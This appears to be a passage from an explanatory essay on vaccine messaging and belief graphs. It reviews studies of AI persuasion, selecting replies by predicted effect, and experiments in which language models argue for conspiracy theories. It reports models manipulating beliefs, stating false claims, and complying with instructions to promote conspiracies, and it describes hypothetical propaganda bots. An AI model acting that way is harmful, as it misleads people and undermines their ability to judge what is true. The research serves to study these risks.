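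That format had no measurable effect in two Vermont trials that Clayton, Flynn and colleagues ran with the state health department and reported in *Evaluating the Effects of Vaccine Messaging on Immunization Intentions and Behavior*. In one, 678 parents saw no message, a standard message, a message about how many Vermont parents vaccinate, or a message rebutting myths. Compared with no message, the three messages changed attitudes by 0.8, −1.7 and 1.2 points respectively on a 100-point scale, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The messages also had no measurable effect on beliefs about vaccine safety, intentions to vaccinate, or the vaccination records of the parents' 1,070 children six months later. In the other trial, the department wrote to parents whose children were overdue for vaccines. Letters about social norms or myths did no better than the standard letter,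 though the pandemic cut the follow-up to between one and four months.

These results don't contradict the 2015 experiment, because neither trial tested a message focused on the dangers of disease. Many parents in the survey trial also already favored vaccines, which left little room for improvement. Since the myth message didn't change beliefs about safety, the trial can't show what would have happened to intentions if those beliefs had changed.

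Other trials suggest that changing the belief is often the hard part. Parsons, Newby and French (2018) pooled 16 studies of messages about disease risk and found no appreciable increase in vaccination, although people came to think infection somewhat more likely. An older analysis by Sheeran, Harris and Epton found an increase, but included only five studies, all with messages that had raised people's sense of risk. This fits the idea that perceived risk affects vaccination but most messages don't raise it enough, although five studies selected in this way are limited evidence.

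The best evidence for the graphs themselves comes from a 2023 follow-up by Powell, Weisman and Markman, which included five survey studies with 3,196 people in total. Their model accurately predicted how people would revise their beliefs after reading educational material. It also helped them design a new message that encouraged vaccination and understand how opinions shifted during the 2019 measles outbreaks. The 2018 paper had called for tests of this kind, which are much stronger evidence than filling in missing survey answers. But the designers might have found an effective message without a graph. Measuring what the graph adds would require comparing messages chosen with it against messages that experienced health educators chose without it.

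In 2025, Weisman and Gibson applied the method to a different disease in *Modeling a network of beliefs surrounding parents’ endorsement of COVID vaccines*. They surveyed 1,524 American parents and asked what advice they would give a friend about vaccinating a child against COVID. The resulting graph had 32 arrows. The researchers chose the direction of six of them at random because the data and the tier rule did not determine it. On held-out data, predicted and actual scores correlated at r = 0.84.

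Weisman and Gibson then simulated a change of the same size in each belief. Beliefs about how well the vaccines work, for the child and for the community, had the largest effects. Beliefs about the severity of COVID in children had little effect, whereas for measles both disease severity and vaccine danger had been effective targets. A graph for one vaccine can therefore mislead a persuader about another. One of the six random arrows also joins the beliefs about individual protection and community benefits. If it runs from individual protection to community benefits, a message about individual protection is counted as changing both beliefs, and if it runs the other way, the community message is.

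Assuming an equal change in every belief ignores how far a campaign could move each one, which decided Davis's example. Suppose the simulation had given effects of 0.5 for vaccine effectiveness and 0.3 for vaccine danger, and a campaign could shift the first by 0.1 or the second by 0.2. Targeting danger would then work better, changing intentions by 0.06 rather than 0.05. Small trials of draft messages could measure how far each belief moves. But the same trials could measure each message's effect on intentions directly, so the persuader would need the graph mainly to decide which messages to try.

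## How does Davis's warning about AI compare with the evidence?

In a single sentence at the end of the post, Davis warns that reading text from an untrusted source could become dangerous if AI systems produce most words, work out the causal graph behind their readers' beliefs, and use it to make them believe something else. Davis gives no date or probability. Davis's underlying concern was that most people have to rely on authorities for most questions and can only hope that those authorities are trying to inform them.

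The part of the warning about AI writing most words matters because a reader can avoid one manipulative author but not most of the available text. The other two parts describe how a single message could do harm, so they would matter even if AI wrote only a small share of text.

### How others took up the idea

Two essays on AI persuasion link to Davis's post. In *Persuasion Tools* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo listed six kinds of tool, including software for testing political messages, chatbots, "coaches" that advise a human persuader, and drugs that make people suggestible. He expected slow progress and improving defenses, so he predicted only a modest decline in society's ability to work out what is true. But he gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than making AI systems do what people intend.

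One of Kokotajlo's examples is a system that has learned from millions of conversations which sequence of topics flusters a certain kind of person. After a tactful change of subject, half of these people accept an argument made the following week, compared with the usual 10%. Such a system needs records of what worked, but not an explanation of why people hold their beliefs.

Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) is closer to Davis's idea. Barnes notes that knowing the causal structure of someone's beliefs allows more targeted persuasion. But she also argues that being easy to manipulate would have harmed our ancestors, so evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change what people do in important matters. She was more worried about AI companions and assistants, which could spend as much time with a person as a spouse does. She gave a 15% chance that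 "highly competent persuasion" would arrive at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods, and called her numbers "very made-up".

Davis returned to AI propaganda in 2022 in *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a response to Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's outline of how society might treat AI systems. Davis imagines a Senate campaign that trains "propaganda AIs" to argue with voters on social media. The candidate loses, but the bots keep posting increasingly strained appeals for donations. Davis uses the example to question whether human rights such as freedom of speech suit AI systems. For a bot shaped entirely by training to persuade, being silenced might be as bad as suffocation is for a human. The underlying problem is that the campaign gave the bots a goal whose results nobody wants. The bots learn from comparisons with highly rated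 political advertisements and don't use belief graphs.

### How much AI text is there, and does it persuade?

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) say that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, and that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use it to hold text conversations with the public. That share may still be well under half, so this doesn't show that AI writes most words. Much AI text, such as a work email drafted by a chatbot, also isn't meant to change anyone's beliefs.

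There is much better evidence that AI can change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the AI, the conversations moved opinion 9.4 points relative to a control group.

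Davis's warning was about reading, and the researchers also tested 200-word messages without conversation. Conversation was more persuasive than a message by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. The messages alone must therefore have moved opinion by about 7 points.

The 2026 experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. But when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4.

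A few minutes with a stranger can therefore change opinions more than Barnes's evolutionary argument might suggest, though most of the change fades. But the argument was mainly about important actions, and these were opinions on policy. Barnes's standard for highly competent persuasion was also harder to meet, since it required half of people to trust the AI over other sources for the next few days despite knowing in advance that it might lie to them.

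All of these participants were paid to take surveys, and both research teams doubted that many people would otherwise sit through such long, dense conversations.

### Does it help to know why people believe things?

Jones and Bergen cite both Kokotajlo and Barnes in their 2024 review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. They list personalization and the ability to reason about other minds among the things that could make AI persuasive, but note that some studies found only a limited advantage from tailoring messages to their readers.

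The 2025 experiments tested personalization on a large scale. Some models received each person's initial rating and written reasons for it. In other versions, the researchers used this information and nine demographic and political details to train the model or choose among its replies. Across all methods, personalization added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

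These results count against the idea that knowing people's reasons is the key to persuading them, but they don't rule it out. Models without the extra information could still get people's reasons from the conversation, so the 0.43 points measure only the benefit of having them in advance. A paragraph of reasons also leaves out how much each belief matters to the person's conclusion, which a belief graph would include.

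In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave the persuader more exact information. In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it, and the target knows only five of the nine effects. Learning two of the missing facts would win the target over, but learning all of them would lead the target to a different proposal, so the persuader has to decide what to reveal and what to leave out.

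In some games, the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, while in others the persuader had to ask or guess. The researchers compared human persuaders with o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

| Target | o3, target's views hidden | o3, target's views shown | Humans, hidden | Humans, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly rational program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person playing an assigned role | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
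| Person with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

o3 succeeded against the program only when it could see the target's views. With role-playing people, the difference between 51% and 66% was not statistically significant. With people's real values, the gap was large, but it came from only 41 games and was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games.

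Moore and colleagues also calculated what the program would have chosen after the conversations with role-playing people. When the people's views were hidden, o3 persuaded 51% of them but would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. This is partly because the program kept its first choice in a tie, while people may have been willing to do the persuader a favor when they had nothing to lose. But o3 also asked only about 0.4 questions per game about what people knew or wanted, while revealing 4.4 facts. It evidently didn't need a good model of its listeners to persuade them. Newer models may be better at finding out what a listener thinks.

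*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) also used Bayesian networks, but to imitate listeners. The researchers built small belief graphs for 27 debate topics. In one graph, the belief that short videos reduce attention spans could support the belief that social media make people stupid. Software splits each persuasive message into claims, adjusts the probabilities of related beliefs, and writes a reply that matches the updated beliefs.

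A language model rated how human each listener seemed. The belief-graph version scored 81 out of 100, real people scored 80, and an ordinary language model playing the listener scored about 65. Describing the graph to the ordinary model didn't help. The researchers did not use the graphs to choose messages for real people. A persuader could practice on a belief-graph listener, which would come close to what Davis described, but a simulation that seems human doesn't necessarily predict what will persuade a real person.

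### Persuasion by volume and by selection

The best-supported explanation for AI's advantage is that it makes more claims. In the 2026 contest with human experts, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

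The researchers could not tell why the number of claims matters. Each claim may persuade a little, or a long list may make a case look strong. More claims may also make it more likely that one addresses something the listener cares about. In that case, making many claims partly substitutes for using a belief graph. Davis's health authority could afford only one campaign. If it could run both and their effects added up, it would gain 0.07 + 0.09 = 0.16 and would not need to compare them. A chatbot can raise both topics in one reply at almost no extra cost.

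AI can also choose messages by their expected effect without an explanation of why they work. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, and made a small one roughly as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

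This procedure has the goal Davis warned about, choosing whatever will change the reader's mind, but it uses a predictor trained on past conversations instead of a causal graph. The predictor doesn't require a model of which beliefs support which.

It also favors neither truth nor falsehood, as Davis expected. Selecting replies this way reduced the share of accurate claims from open-source models by 2.2 percentage points. Telling models to use facts and evidence sometimes reduced accuracy much more, for example from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be mostly a by-product of making many claims.

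Readers have trouble spotting false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

### Changing what people do

Davis's calculation changes a decision by changing the beliefs behind it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same methods work for changing beliefs and changing decisions. They asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, in two experiments with 14,779 people in total. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

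The versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few versions and strategies, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. Still, giving people information about the issue was among the most effective ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures.

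Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A graph in which support for a cause leads to action would miss much of the effect on signatures. It might do better if it included other beliefs, such as whether one more signature makes a difference.

### Persuading people of truths and falsehoods

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 3,996 Americans to test whether people resist false claims more than true ones. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model argued for or against it. About 91% of the theories were false.

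In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. With standard GPT-4o, the changes were 11.9 and 12.9 points. Neither difference between the two versions was statistically significant.

In the soft-drink example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the false claim remains the better choice unless listeners' resistance cuts its effect by more than a quarter. The first conspiracy experiment is precise enough to show that truth is unlikely to have an advantage of more than about one point. The second is consistent with an advantage of up to 3.6 points, which would be a cut of just over a quarter. Resistance therefore probably wouldn't change the advertiser's decision, at least if soda buyers resemble people who are undecided about a conspiracy theory.

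Arguing for the truth had a larger effect on some other measures. In the first experiment, the AI changed belief by at least 40 points in 16% of people when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. In the fourth, the proportion of people willing to share a mock online post supporting their theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, and the proportion willing to share one opposing it rose by 22. Arguing for the theory had little effect on either. The experiment measured people's intentions rather than actual sharing.

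An instruction to use only accurate arguments reduced the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory to 4.6 points, but arguing against one still lowered belief by 11.0. Sometimes the model was told to argue for the conspiracy accurately and ended up arguing against it. Requiring accuracy therefore removes most of the effect for an operator who wants to spread false beliefs, but little of it for one who wants to correct them.

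But true claims can mislead, as they did when Coca-Cola publicized research on exercise. In each of the first two experiments, belief in the conspiracy rose by about 11 points even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting it.

Later models differed in whether they would promote a theory. GPT-5.2 usually argued against it even when told to argue for it, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

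The same persuasive ability has clear benefits. When AI argued against conspiracy theories, it also reduced belief in others that the conversation hadn't mentioned. In the contest with professional canvassers, an AI collected about 15 pence more of each participant's £1 bonus for Save the Children, though the researchers found no effect on donations about four and a half months later.

AI can also undo some of the damage. After the first conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues told participants in the promotion group that the AI had misled them, and used another AI to rebut its false claims. Their belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But a propagandist has no reason to provide a correction, and readers may not realize they need one. Before the correction, participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracies and the one that debunked them as about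 equally unbiased.
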